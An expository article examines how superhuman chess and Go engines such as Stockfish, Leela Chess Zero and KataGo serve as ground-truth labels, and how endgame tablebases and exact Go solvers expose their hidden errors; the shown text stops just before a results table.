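# Hidden errors of superhuman game engines used as ground truth

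## What an engine's verdict is and how it becomes a label

A game engine is a program that evaluates positions in a board game and chooses moves. The best-known chess engines are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. In Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory with stones, the strongest open-source engine is KataGo. Machines overtook people in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. The gap has grown much wider since. The Stockfish developers described version 18 at its release as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. According to the Stockfish FAQ, nobody can measure the difference because a person would first have to get a handful of draws and wins against the program.

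Researchers use game engines as a source of correct answers. They give the engine a position and a search budget, which limits how far it looks ahead and is counted in positions, depth or seconds. The engine returns an evaluation or a best move, and this output is its verdict. The verdict becomes an engine label when someone stores it as the right answer for training or testing another system. But engines still make mistakes, and hardly anyone can find them by looking at the board. Even defining a mistake requires a standard that does not depend on any engine.

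### Exact value

Chess and Go involve no chance and no hidden information, and every game must end. In chess, repeated positions or a long stretch without progress lead to a draw, and the Go rules that engines use forbid recreating an earlier board. Every position therefore has an exact value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. This value is calculated backwards from finished games, which count as +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. For any earlier position s, the exact value V(s) is the largest V among the positions White can reach if it is White's turn, and the smallest V among those Black can reach if it is Black's. In Go, the same method can use the final score in points instead. A mistake is a move that makes the exact value worse for the player who makes it, such as one that turns a win into a draw, so choosing a slower win is not a mistake.

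Every position has such a value, but for most positions nobody can work it out. A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves each turn, so looking ten plies ahead (a ply is a move by one side) leads to 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, positions. Stockfish on the best hardware searches a little over 500 million positions a second. At that speed, ten plies would take about two weeks and twelve plies about 34 years, and a game can easily last a hundred plies.

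An endgame tablebase is a database, built by working backward from final positions, that holds the exact value of every chess position with few pieces. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that tablebases now cover all positions with seven pieces or fewer, and that eight-piece ones are under construction. Go does not simplify in this way, because the board fills up as the game goes on. Exact solvers, which prove a value instead of estimating it, can handle small boards and certain endgames that split into independent regions. Ordinary openings and middlegames in both games have exact values, but these are unknown. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, mention the common but unproven belief that perfect chess is a draw.

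### Alpha-beta search

An engine cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops early and estimates the value of an unfinished position (Klein 2022, *Neural Networks for Chess*, introduction). Every verdict therefore combines calculation and guesswork, in a way that differs between the two main engine designs.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) illustrates with a very small tree. The first player has two moves, a and b, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to a lead to positions that the evaluation function scores at 3 and 6. The opponent would pick the 3, so a is worth 3. The first reply to b leads to a position worth 2, so b is worth at most 2. The search can skip the second reply to b because no score there could make b better than a.

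In a tree with w moves per position and depth d, a full search evaluates w^d final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates only w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 if it always tries the best move first, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For the ten-ply chess search above, that is about 49 million positions, which takes a tenth of a second instead of two weeks. Engines get close to this minimum by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, using the results of each search to order the moves in the next.

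Alpha-beta returns exactly the value that a full search to the same depth would return, but Stockfish also cuts lines by rule of thumb. One such rule assumes that passing the turn would be worse than making a move. That is usually true, but it fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm. According to the FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average at depth 50, out of the 20 to 40 available. Its developers say that it discards more than 90% of moves and therefore misses some short checkmates that a plain search would find at a lower depth. A "depth 20" label therefore means that the engine examined only a small fraction of the possible 20-ply lines.

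A small neural network scores the position at the end of each line in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor. The developers trained Stockfish 16's network on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish, so its scores were already based partly on engine labels.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the time, and used large neural networks to choose them. A policy network proposes moves before any search, and a value network estimates the result, though the two are usually outputs of one network. The search consists of repeated visits, each of which starts from the current position and follows moves down the search tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The networks evaluate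 that position once, and the search adds the estimated result to the average for each move along the path.

At every step of the walk the engine takes the move with the highest PUCT score:

Q(s,a) + C · P(a|s) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is the candidate move. N(s,a) is the number of earlier visits to a, and the sum over all legal moves b is the total number of visits so far. Q(s,a) is the average value estimate from the visits to a, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. P(a|s) is the prior probability that the policy network gives a. C sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

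Suppose C is 1.5 and a position has had 100 visits, so that the square root is 10. Move X has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 10/81, or 0.41. Move Y has a prior of 0.39, 20 visits and an average of 0.15, so its score is 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.39 × 10/21, or 0.43. The next visit goes to Y, although its average is lower. A third move, Z, has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. If unvisited moves start from an average of 0, Z scores 0.15. As long as X keeps its average of 0.30, Z cannot receive its first visit until 0.015 times the square root of the total visits exceeds 0.30, which takes more than 400 visits. A search with a smaller budget will therefore miss Z, even if it is the only winning move.

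The exact threshold depends on the settings. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts C at 2.5 and raises it slowly with the visit count. At 2.5, the wait for Z would be about 144 visits. The general pattern is the same across settings. *Chess AI* (2021) describes high priors and values steering the search at first, with the sampled averages taking over as visits accumulate. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

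The two designs also combine estimates differently, so they probably make different errors. Alpha-beta passes a single final score up to the root, so one badly wrong score can decide the verdict. Averaging lets scattered errors cancel, which Silver and colleagues offered as a reason for AlphaZero's success, but it responds slowly to a refutation. If a move averages 0.30 after 100 visits and the search then finds a refutation worth −1, it takes 30 more visits to that refutation to bring the average down to zero, whereas alpha-beta would change the move's value at once. Playing strength has not shown either method to be the right one. Stockfish adopted a neural network but kept alpha-beta, and Haque and colleagues describe the two designs as on a par in chess.

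### What self-play fits the networks to

AlphaZero's networks started from random weights and improved by playing against themselves, 44 million games in the case of chess, with 800 simulations in each search. Training adjusted the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The game's result, z, is −1, 0 or +1. The value network's estimate for a position from that game is v, and the first term pulls v towards z. In the second term, p_a is the policy network's probability for move a, and π_a is the search probability of that move, derived from its share of the visits. The last term keeps the weights small.

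This formula does not include the exact value of a position. The value network fits the average result of games between imperfect copies of the same engine, and the policy network fits the output of the engine's own search. The difference from exact value is harmless where perfect play and the engine's play lead to the same results. Where both copies misplay some kind of position in the same way, the results may not reveal the error, and a kind of position that never comes up supplies no target at all. Go engines have a well-known weakness with cyclic groups, which are connected chains of stones that close into a ring around other stones. KataGo also trains on the final score and the ownership of each point of territory, which makes its output more detailed, but these targets still come from its own games.

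### What the numbers mean

Chess engines traditionally give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +0.40 means an advantage of 40 centipawns. The unit is awkward because steps of the same size can affect the result differently. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that a step from 0 to 1 pawn leaves a position quite holdable for the weaker side, a step from 1 to 2 mostly loses it, and a step from 10 to 11 changes nothing. Since 2019, Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In one sample output, an evaluation of +0.33 appears with 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses.

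Stockfish has also changed what its scores mean. A score of +1.00 now means that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of itself at a fixed time limit, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. A third of a pawn therefore means different things in the two engines.

None of these numbers is an exact value, which in chess can only be a win, a draw or a loss. An engine may reasonably give +0.4 to a draw that is unpleasant to defend or to a win that it has not yet found. Judging the verdict right or wrong requires first converting it to one of the three exact values, for instance by counting everything above +1.00 as a win, everything below −1.00 as a loss and the rest as draws. The measured error rate then depends partly on the chosen thresholds. Probabilities have the same problem, since they describe games between fallible engines. A 40% chance of winning can be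 accurate for an exact draw if defenders often go wrong in it.

Best moves are easier to check because the check requires access to the exact values but no conversion. Haque and colleagues test whether the engine's move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, and they leave out positions that were already lost.

### Superhuman and perfect

"Superhuman" compares an engine with people rather than with the exact values that define perfect play, so an engine can be far better than every human and still be an unknown distance from perfect. Martin Müller, who presented the work of Haque and colleagues, argues that strong engines do make mistakes. Perfect play from a fixed starting position always gives the same result, either a win for the same side or a draw, but strong engines get mixed results when they play against themselves.

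The same reasoning applies to published matches between two different engines. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games of Go against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, at a minute per move. AlphaZero won 31 of its 50 games as White and 29 of its 50 as Black, so White won 52 games overall and Black won 48. Whichever colour wins with perfect play, at least 48 of those games contain a mistake. This is a weak estimate of how often the engines erred. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the result guarantees only 48 mistakes in 20,000 moves, or about a quarter of one per cent, and it does not identify any of them.

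The argument has less evidence to support it in chess. According to the Stockfish developers, top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings. Perfect play would produce the same result if chess is a draw, but so would two engines that couldn't punish each other's mistakes.

Playing each opening twice, with the colours swapped, avoids this problem. The two games form a game pair. If the opening is worth V to White, a perfect player scores at least V with White and at least −V with Black, so it can never lose the pair. An engine that loses a pair has therefore made at least one mistake in it. When the Stockfish developers released version 19 in September 2026, they reported that it won more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it lost. Version 19 also lost some pairs, so the current engine makes mistakes too, at least at the time limits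 of those tests.

### Two recipes for labels

ChessBench shows the practice at a very large scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could imitate Stockfish without search. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. They then ran Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, for 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations and took 8,864 days of computing time.

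Ruoss and colleagues turned centipawns into a win percentage with a formula from Lichess, 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). An evaluation of +0.40 becomes 53.7%, and +1.00 becomes 59.1%. On Stockfish's own scale, +1.00 means 50% wins with most of the rest drawn, an expected score nearer 75%, so the choice of formula alone changes the label considerably. They set every forced mate to 100%, took the highest-scoring move as the best one, and broke ties arbitrarily. The paper calls the resulting values "ground truth".

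The paper's tournament shows how much the time budget matters. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the version that made the labels, reached a rating of 2711. The same program with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time, reached 2935. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 224 points means that the stronger version would score about 78% against the weaker. The labels came from the weaker version because the training method needed a value for every legal move.

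Because the labels set all mates to 100%, a network trained on them could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In winning positions it therefore switched between plans and sometimes failed to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish pick the move in such positions.

Stockfish 16 is now three major versions old, but its labels are still in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on the ChessBench best moves, which came from Stockfish 16, and graded the network's choices against a newer version of the same engine, Stockfish 17, at depth 20.

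*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) uses engine scores to grade people's answers on only 24 chess positions. Small groups discussed the positions, and the researchers measured whether their answers improved. Each position had five candidate moves (Stockfish's choice and four plausible alternatives). The researchers scored the candidates with Stockfish 17.1, running on one thread with 128 MB of memory for its table of searched positions and a limit of 100,000 nodes (positions examined). One of their measures is the expected score p_W + 0.5 p_D, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The average change in raw pawn units after discussion had been too imprecise to be useful, at −0.9 pawns with a confidence interval from −14.8 to +12.9.

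A node count is easier to reproduce than a time limit, because a faster machine searches more in 50 milliseconds. But 100,000 nodes is not much, since the Stockfish FAQ gives even a million as an example of shallow analysis. The 321 recorded discussions cover only 24 positions, so one wrong best move would mis-score about 13 discussions on average. Zhu and colleagues call the engine's evaluations an "objective, graded measure of decision quality". The evaluations are graded, and they are objective in that they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but that doesn't guarantee that all 24 best moves are correct.

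For any dataset of this kind, the label error rate, written e, is the fraction of labels that differ from the exact value. These errors are hard to detect because human experts are too weak to overrule the engine in most positions, and a stronger engine's verdict may also be wrong. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase gives the exact value.

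## Chess engines checked against endgame tablebases

### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase program works backward from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, with White to move and with Black to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move. Any position with a move into one of these is a win in one ply. The program then finds the positions where every legal move gives the opponent such a win, and marks them as lost in two plies. From those it finds the wins in three plies, then the losses in four, and it continues until a pass adds nothing new. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

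A capture or promotion leads to a position in another table, so the program has to build that table first. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the chess site in February 2026, reports that a table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece tables. If pawns could only become queens, it would depend on 8, but some results would then be wrong, since in rare positions the only good move is to promote to a lesser piece.

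The finished table stores the outcome of each position and usually a distance to some goal. A program finds the best moves by looking up the position after each legal move and comparing the results, without estimating anything.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase set in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. With eight pieces there are almost a hundred times as many positions, about 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Marc Bourzutschky and Lichess have put 1.3% of these online, namely those in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, which greatly reduces the number of other tables needed. This 1.3% includes about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach in games.

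Lichess describes the full set of eight-piece tablebases as "not on the horizon". De Man has written a program that could build it on ordinary hardware. Posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum exchange with Koistinen (2026), he counted 2,520 tables and about two petabytes of data, and estimated that a single machine would need "many decades". He did not expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030.

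### The 50-move rule

A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so a position's exact value depends on how many such moves have been played as well as on the board. In the longest seven-piece ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture, about ten times the 100 that the rule allows. Chess programmers call this a cursed win, meaning that White can eventually force mate but Black can claim a draw long before then. The new eight-piece tables contain a 584-move win, which IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes as of strictly theoretical interest for the same reason.

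Some tables count the plies to checkmate, but a player who follows the shortest route to mate may run into the 50-move rule first. The standard seven-piece tables instead count the moves to the next winning capture or pawn move, either of which resets the rule's counter. Lichess calls this the only common measure that reliably avoids the 50-move rule where that is possible.

A cursed win is a position that would be winning if the fifty-move rule didn't make it a draw. An engine that scores such a position as a draw is correct under tournament rules, but its score counts as an error when checked against a tablebase that ignores the fifty-move rule. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to apply the rule before they count engine errors.

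### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero 0.27 on three endings with three pieces and six with four. They had the engine choose one move in every legal position where the available moves led to different results, counting mirror images once. The four-piece endings contained 20.6 million such positions.

The team used two networks from the same training run. The weak one, rated 1717 on the project's self-play scale, had received 60 updates since random play. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best of its generation up to May 2021. Each network played once without search, taking the move with the highest policy probability, and once with 400 simulations (called visits earlier). The team ran the search on a single thread to make it repeatable and switched off a feature that abandons unpromising moves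 early.

With three pieces the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search, and none with it. Four pieces were harder. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis with the same title, adds the counts for 800 and 1,600 simulations. These are the strong network's mistakes:

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | No search | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
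|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of the four-piece positions. The first 400 simulations removed 98.5% of those mistakes, and each doubling of the simulation count after that removed nearly two-thirds of the rest. Pawn against pawn, apparently the simplest ending in the table, accounts for more than half of the mistakes that remained after 1,600 simulations.

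Search did not make up for poor training. Without search, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of the positions. With 1,600 simulations, it still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

The paper's percentages for pawn against rook contradict its counts, which fit the rest of the data. According to the percentages, errors in won positions doubled with search, from 0.20% to 0.41%, even though total errors in that ending fell from 13,227 to 196.

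Leela's training may also have used tablebases. killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, described a trial in which the project's server took finished self-play games and replaced their results with tablebase results once five or fewer pieces remained. Haque and colleagues do not say whether their networks were trained this way. If they were, the value network learned from exact results in the endings the study tested, but its training results for middlegame positions still depended on all the moves that two imperfect players made before the ending. These counts would then make the engine look more accurate than it is in middlegames.

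### Decision depth

To find out which positions cause the remaining errors, Haque and colleagues sorted them by decision depth, which is roughly how far ahead a player would have to calculate to tell the good moves from the bad ones with certainty. For a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate if the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the same count after the losing move that delays checkmate longest. If Black can draw but also has three moves that lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies, the decision depth is 17.

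Without search, the network made mistakes at both low and high decision depths, and its error rate was highest at depths with few positions. The natural explanation is that such positions were rare in its training games, but Haque counted positions only in the tablebase and left checking the training games to future work.

In queen against rook, searching with 400 simulations removed every mistake at low decision depths. According to Müller's later talk on the work of Haque and colleagues, this included all mistakes below 35 plies. But a few shallow errors remained in queen against queen and pawn against queen.

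When a line in the search tree ends in checkmate, the search records a definite result instead of the network's estimate. At a low decision depth, a few hundred simulations reach enough checkmates to correct a bad prior or estimate. When the mate is 50 plies away, hardly any line gets that far, and the search mostly averages more estimates from the same network. If the network misjudges related positions in the same direction, averaging its estimates does not remove the error.

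Long wins lead to mistakes only when the network is wrong, because search then cannot quickly correct the error. In king, queen and rook against king and queen, the longest win takes 131 plies, but the strong network gave a winning move the highest probability and the highest value from the start, and search never switched to another move.

### Kc3

One position shows this happening. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White has four legal moves, all with the king, and the strong network considered three of them seriously:

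| Move | Exact value | Prior P | Value estimate after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| Kd3 | win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| Kd5 | win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

The decision depth is 59, so White needs 30 moves to win against the best defence, presumably because the new queen still has to beat the rook. The estimate of 0.9144 for Kc3 is far too high, since the move only draws and a draw is worth 0. The estimate for Kd5 is also poor, but it is too low.

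Both parts of the PUCT score initially favour Kc3, which has the highest prior and the highest average value Q. As Kc3 gains visits, the second part of its score shrinks, so the search sends some simulations to the other two moves and the three scores stay close together. But a small lead in Q can sustain a large lead in visits. With C at 1.5 and 1,600 total simulations, a Q lead of little more than 0.01 would keep Kc3 at 900 visits against 500 for Kd3.

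Haque ran the search far beyond the usual budget to see when it would recover. Kc3 had the highest average value (Q) for about 6,000 simulations. After that, Kd3's Q kept improving and the move drew more of the new visits. But the engine would not play Kd3 until that move also had more total visits (N) than Kc3, at about 12,000 simulations.

Leela's self-play games used 800 simulations a move. If this position had come up in one of them with this network, the search would have given most of its visits to Kc3, the wrong move, which would then have become the training target for the policy network.

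Search can also replace a correct move with a mistake. In another position White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. The policy network narrowly favoured pushing the pawn to d4, which wins. The value network rated the position after d4 at 0.1053 and the position after the king move Kb3, which draws, at 0.1457. At 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations the engine played Kb3. In the winning line, which is 17 plies long, both pawns promote, White's first. After three queen checks, Black's king has to step aside and White takes the black queen. At about 2,200 simulations the search reached positions late in this line, which the value network rated above 0.99, and the average value for d4 jumped. From 2,700 simulations the engine played d4.

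### Five pieces

Haque also tested one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, on a 1% sample. After removing positions without a meaningful choice, 830,716 remained. The error rates in per cent were:

| Search | Won positions | Drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.137 | 5.186 | 1.857 |
| 400 simulations | 0.040 | 0.297 | 0.086 |
| 800 simulations | 0.025 | 0.170 | 0.052 |
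| 1,600 simulations | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.028 |

Without search, the overall mistake rate is eight times the four-piece average. At 1,600 simulations it is about 65 times the four-piece average, because doubling the budget removed only 40% to 46% of the mistakes here, compared with nearly two-thirds in the four-piece endings. At the largest budget, the engine still gave away about one draw in a thousand.

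In one position from this ending, the search took far longer to correct its error than it did with Kc3. White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1, against a king on a8 and a queen on f5. The policy network chose Re5, which wins, and the search kept that move for its first 36 simulations. It then switched to one drawing king move and later to another, and did not return to a winning move until after 80,187 simulations. Raising the budget from 30 simulations to 50,000 would therefore have replaced a winning move with a drawing one.

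Haque concludes that performance gets worse as pieces are added. That is plausible, but Haque compared six endings with a single one chosen partly for its difficulty.

### Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) ran a similar test on both engines. It used 17 endings with 18.4 million positions in all, again taking 1% samples for five pieces. In the main results, where the engines chose moves without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. The widest gap among the four-piece draws was in queen against rook, where Stockfish made mistakes in 9.6% of the positions and Leela in 4.6%.

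The overall ranking depends heavily on the choice of endings. Half of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came from two endings, rook against pawn and bishop plus knight against pawn. Without those two, its error rate falls to 0.90% and Leela's to 1.09%, which puts Stockfish ahead instead of Leela. Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece sets, and Leela in most of the four-piece sets.

These figures also complicate Haque's conclusion about the number of pieces. In won queen-against-pawn positions, giving White an extra bishop, knight or rook raised Leela's error rate from 0.82% to between 1.04% and 1.14%. Stockfish's rate rose with an extra knight but fell with an extra bishop or rook. In drawn rook-against-pawn positions, an extra bishop cut Leela's rate from 3.14% to 1.16%. The kind of ending seems to affect the error rate at least as much as the number of pieces does.

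Three features of the design make the percentages a poor guide to how reliable Stockfish is in normal use. First, Stockfish has no policy network. Its network gives a single evaluation of a position and no move probabilities, and Sadmine and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a "policy" move from it. The most obvious way would be to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the best move, but Stockfish's developers designed the network to work inside a search.

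Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest value on its strength-limiting scale, to match the two engines. The developer's note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) explains that Stockfish converts the requested rating into a reduced skill level. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* how Stockfish, at reduced strength, compares several candidate moves at shallow depth and adds a random bias that can favour a weaker one. This handicap is mildest at the top of the scale but still applies there. The Stockfish FAQ mentions rating lists that put the unrestricted version 15.1 above 4000. The two scales are not directly comparable, but no plausible conversion would close a gap of that size.

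Some of the recorded mistakes seem to result from this set-up. With queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish went wrong in 2,388 won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of these, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish got right. Stockfish should have no trouble with such a one-sided ending once it can look ahead.

The only test with search covered four sets of positions and stopped at 400 nodes. Both engines made far fewer mistakes than without search, and Leela stayed ahead of Stockfish in all four sets. But 400 nodes is a very different amount of search for each engine. Pohl's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* reports that Stockfish 15.1 reached 10 million positions a second on a laptop, so it would search 400 nodes in 0.04 milliseconds. Even the short searches behind the ChessBench labels lasted 50 milliseconds.

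Leela's error rate depends heavily on its settings. In queen against rook, version 0.29 made mistakes without search in 0.99% of positions, while the strong network of 2021 made them in 0.25%. In pawn against pawn, the rates were 1.66% and 0.44%. The two position sets are not identical, but version 0.29 is newer and is unlikely to have become four times worse. More likely, it was given a weaker network to match a rating of 2850.

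A full-strength engine's true error rate in these endings must be much lower than 1% or 2%. Neither study ran Stockfish at its normal strength with a normal search budget, so it is hard to say how much lower its rate is. Leela's results suggest a very small but nonzero rate.

Leela and Stockfish have also since improved. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela gained more than 100 Elo when a new type of network replaced one it had previously used in tournaments, and that Stockfish gained about 46 Elo from version 16 to version 17. Those gains were measured in games between engines, and they can't be converted into a number of endgame mistakes.

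### Endgame errors and the rest of chess

All of these studies grade moves, but many engine labels are evaluations, and either can be wrong when the other is right. In the pawn ending above, the policy network chose the winning move, but the value network rated the resulting position at 0.1053, close to a draw, although it was won.

Grading single moves also misses failures that take many moves to develop. An engine that keeps a winning position on every move but makes no progress commits no mistakes by this definition, yet the game ends in a draw under the 50-move rule. Ruoss and colleagues saw something like this in their networks, which drifted between winning plans. Haque and colleagues list such failures as a question for future work.

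Endings with three to five pieces are a small and unusual part of chess, and the tests weight every legal position equally, whether or not it could plausibly arise in a game. Middlegames are harder to search because they have more pieces and more legal moves, but they also account for most positions in the training games, and many of their mistakes lose material within a few plies, where search is strong. The error rate could be higher or lower there, so these percentages cannot serve as the label error rate e for openings and middlegames. In Go, the comparison uses exact solvers instead of tables.

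In ordinary use, endgame errors may never appear, because an engine can look up positions in a tablebase while it searches. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported a score of 200.00 pawns on entering a won tablebase position, and slightly less when it finds a forced way into one. A score of 199.50, for example, means the tablebase position is 50 plies away. Such a score relies on a table lookup rather than the network's evaluation. Test matches can also hide endgame errors. In Pohl's matches the engines had no tablebases, but the match program ended each game once five pieces were left, so later errors could not change the result.

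Tablebase lookups seem to make little difference to Stockfish's results. Jouni (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, posted a test of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version without tables scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 Elo with a margin of error of 1.46. Either Stockfish already plays most of these endings correctly or its mistakes rarely decide a game between equally strong engines, though the time spent reading the tables may also have offset part of their benefit.

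An engine with the seven-piece tables attached would avoid every mistake of the kind Haque and Sadmine counted. Its evaluations would also improve in positions from which its search can reach a table. In a middlegame with 25 pieces, the search would almost never reach one, and the evaluation would still rest on the network's estimates.

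## Go engines and solved games checked against exact solvers

Go has no equivalent of the chess tablebase, because the board fills up as the game goes on. If only 40 of the 361 points on a 19×19 board are still undecided, and each can be black, white or empty, there are 3⁴⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. That is about 300 times the number of eight-piece chess positions, for just one arrangement of the other 321 points. Exact values in Go therefore come from solvers that prove the result of one position at a time.

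### Splitting an endgame into regions

Late in a Go game, stones that are safe from capture divide the board into separate regions, and a move in one region has no effect on the others. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 1999) describes a solver that exploits this, and an earlier version appears in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996). The program first proves which stones are safe and counts the territory they enclose as settled points. It then searches each remaining region separately to find its value, and combines the results to choose a move on the whole board.

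The local search has to include lines in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have replied in another region. A region's value therefore cannot be expressed as a single number. The notation {a | b} means the score is a if Black moves first in the region and b if White does, counting Black's points as positive. Either entry can itself be a pair if one move does not settle the region.

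The regions that Müller and Gasser evaluate include one worth {0 | −2} and one worth {1 | 0}. Suppose these are the only two left and it is White's turn. If White plays in the {0 | −2} region, White gains two points there, Black takes one point in the other, and the total is −1, a point in White's favour. If White starts in the {1 | 0} region, Black replies in the other and the total is 0.

To find the better move without playing out both orders, the solver calculates each move's incentive, which is how much the move improves the player's position. For White, this is the region's value before the move minus its value afterwards, which gives {0 | −2} − (−2) = {2 | 0} for one move and {1 | 0} − 0 = {1 | 0} for the other. One incentive dominates another if it is at least as good whatever else is on the board, and {2 | 0} dominates {1 | 0}. A move whose incentive dominates all the others is optimal,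 so the solver plays it without further search.

Comparing the points at stake does not always identify the better move. Suppose the {1 | 0} region were {1 | {0 | −10}}, so that a White move there threatens ten points and Black has to answer to hold the score at 0. White can make the threat, let Black answer, and then take the two points elsewhere, for a total of −2. If White takes the two points first, Black can remove the threat and score 1, for a total of −1. The threatening move is better, even though playing first in that region changes its final score by only one point. Some incentives cannot be ranked because the better move depends on the other regions. The solver then runs an ordinary search over only the moves that no other move dominates.

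Splitting the board into separate regions greatly reduces the number of positions to search. Two ten-point regions have at most 118,098 arrangements together, while one twenty-point region can have 3.5 billion. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 2000), a talk with the same title as the earlier paper, compares alpha-beta search with decomposition search on an endgame with six regions and 20 open points. Alpha-beta search examined 463,941,123 positions, and decomposition search examined 48. Decomposition search also solved a full-size problem with 29 regions and a 62-move solution in 1.1 seconds.

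The method needs complete walls and has trouble with ko, a fight in which the players can keep recapturing a single stone. Where the best play depends on a ko, Müller and Gasser's program returns upper and lower bounds instead of a value. Müller accepts that real endgames often mix such calculation with unfinished middlegame fights, though he argues that the local situations are realistic. Frejlak, in *Combinatorial Game Theory Meets Deep Learning*, extends the approach to large, open regions by letting a neural network propose the local moves. The results are correct only if the network proposes the right moves, and Frejlak trained it on KataGo's self-play games. Such a program could share KataGo's errors, so it cannot replace an exact solver as a check on KataGo.

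### KataGo on the Berlekamp–Wolfe problems

The standard test problems come from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. The problems are hard for people too. Husna (2024) recounts in *Analyzing KataGo* that Berlekamp beat one of Japan's champions from an endgame position he had set up, then switched sides and won again.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo 1.12.4 on the book's 22 problems. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested it on 22 modified versions with stronger walls, which let the solver prove that the regions were independent. Another 126 positions came from "perfect games", in which the solver played nine of the modified problems to the end. The last 371 came from simplified versions of problem C.11, which has 29 regions.

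A move was correct if it kept the best possible result. Husna and Müller compared a small, weak network with a strong one, which was among KataGo's best as of October 2022. They averaged five runs because KataGo's choices vary, and these are the percentages of correct moves:

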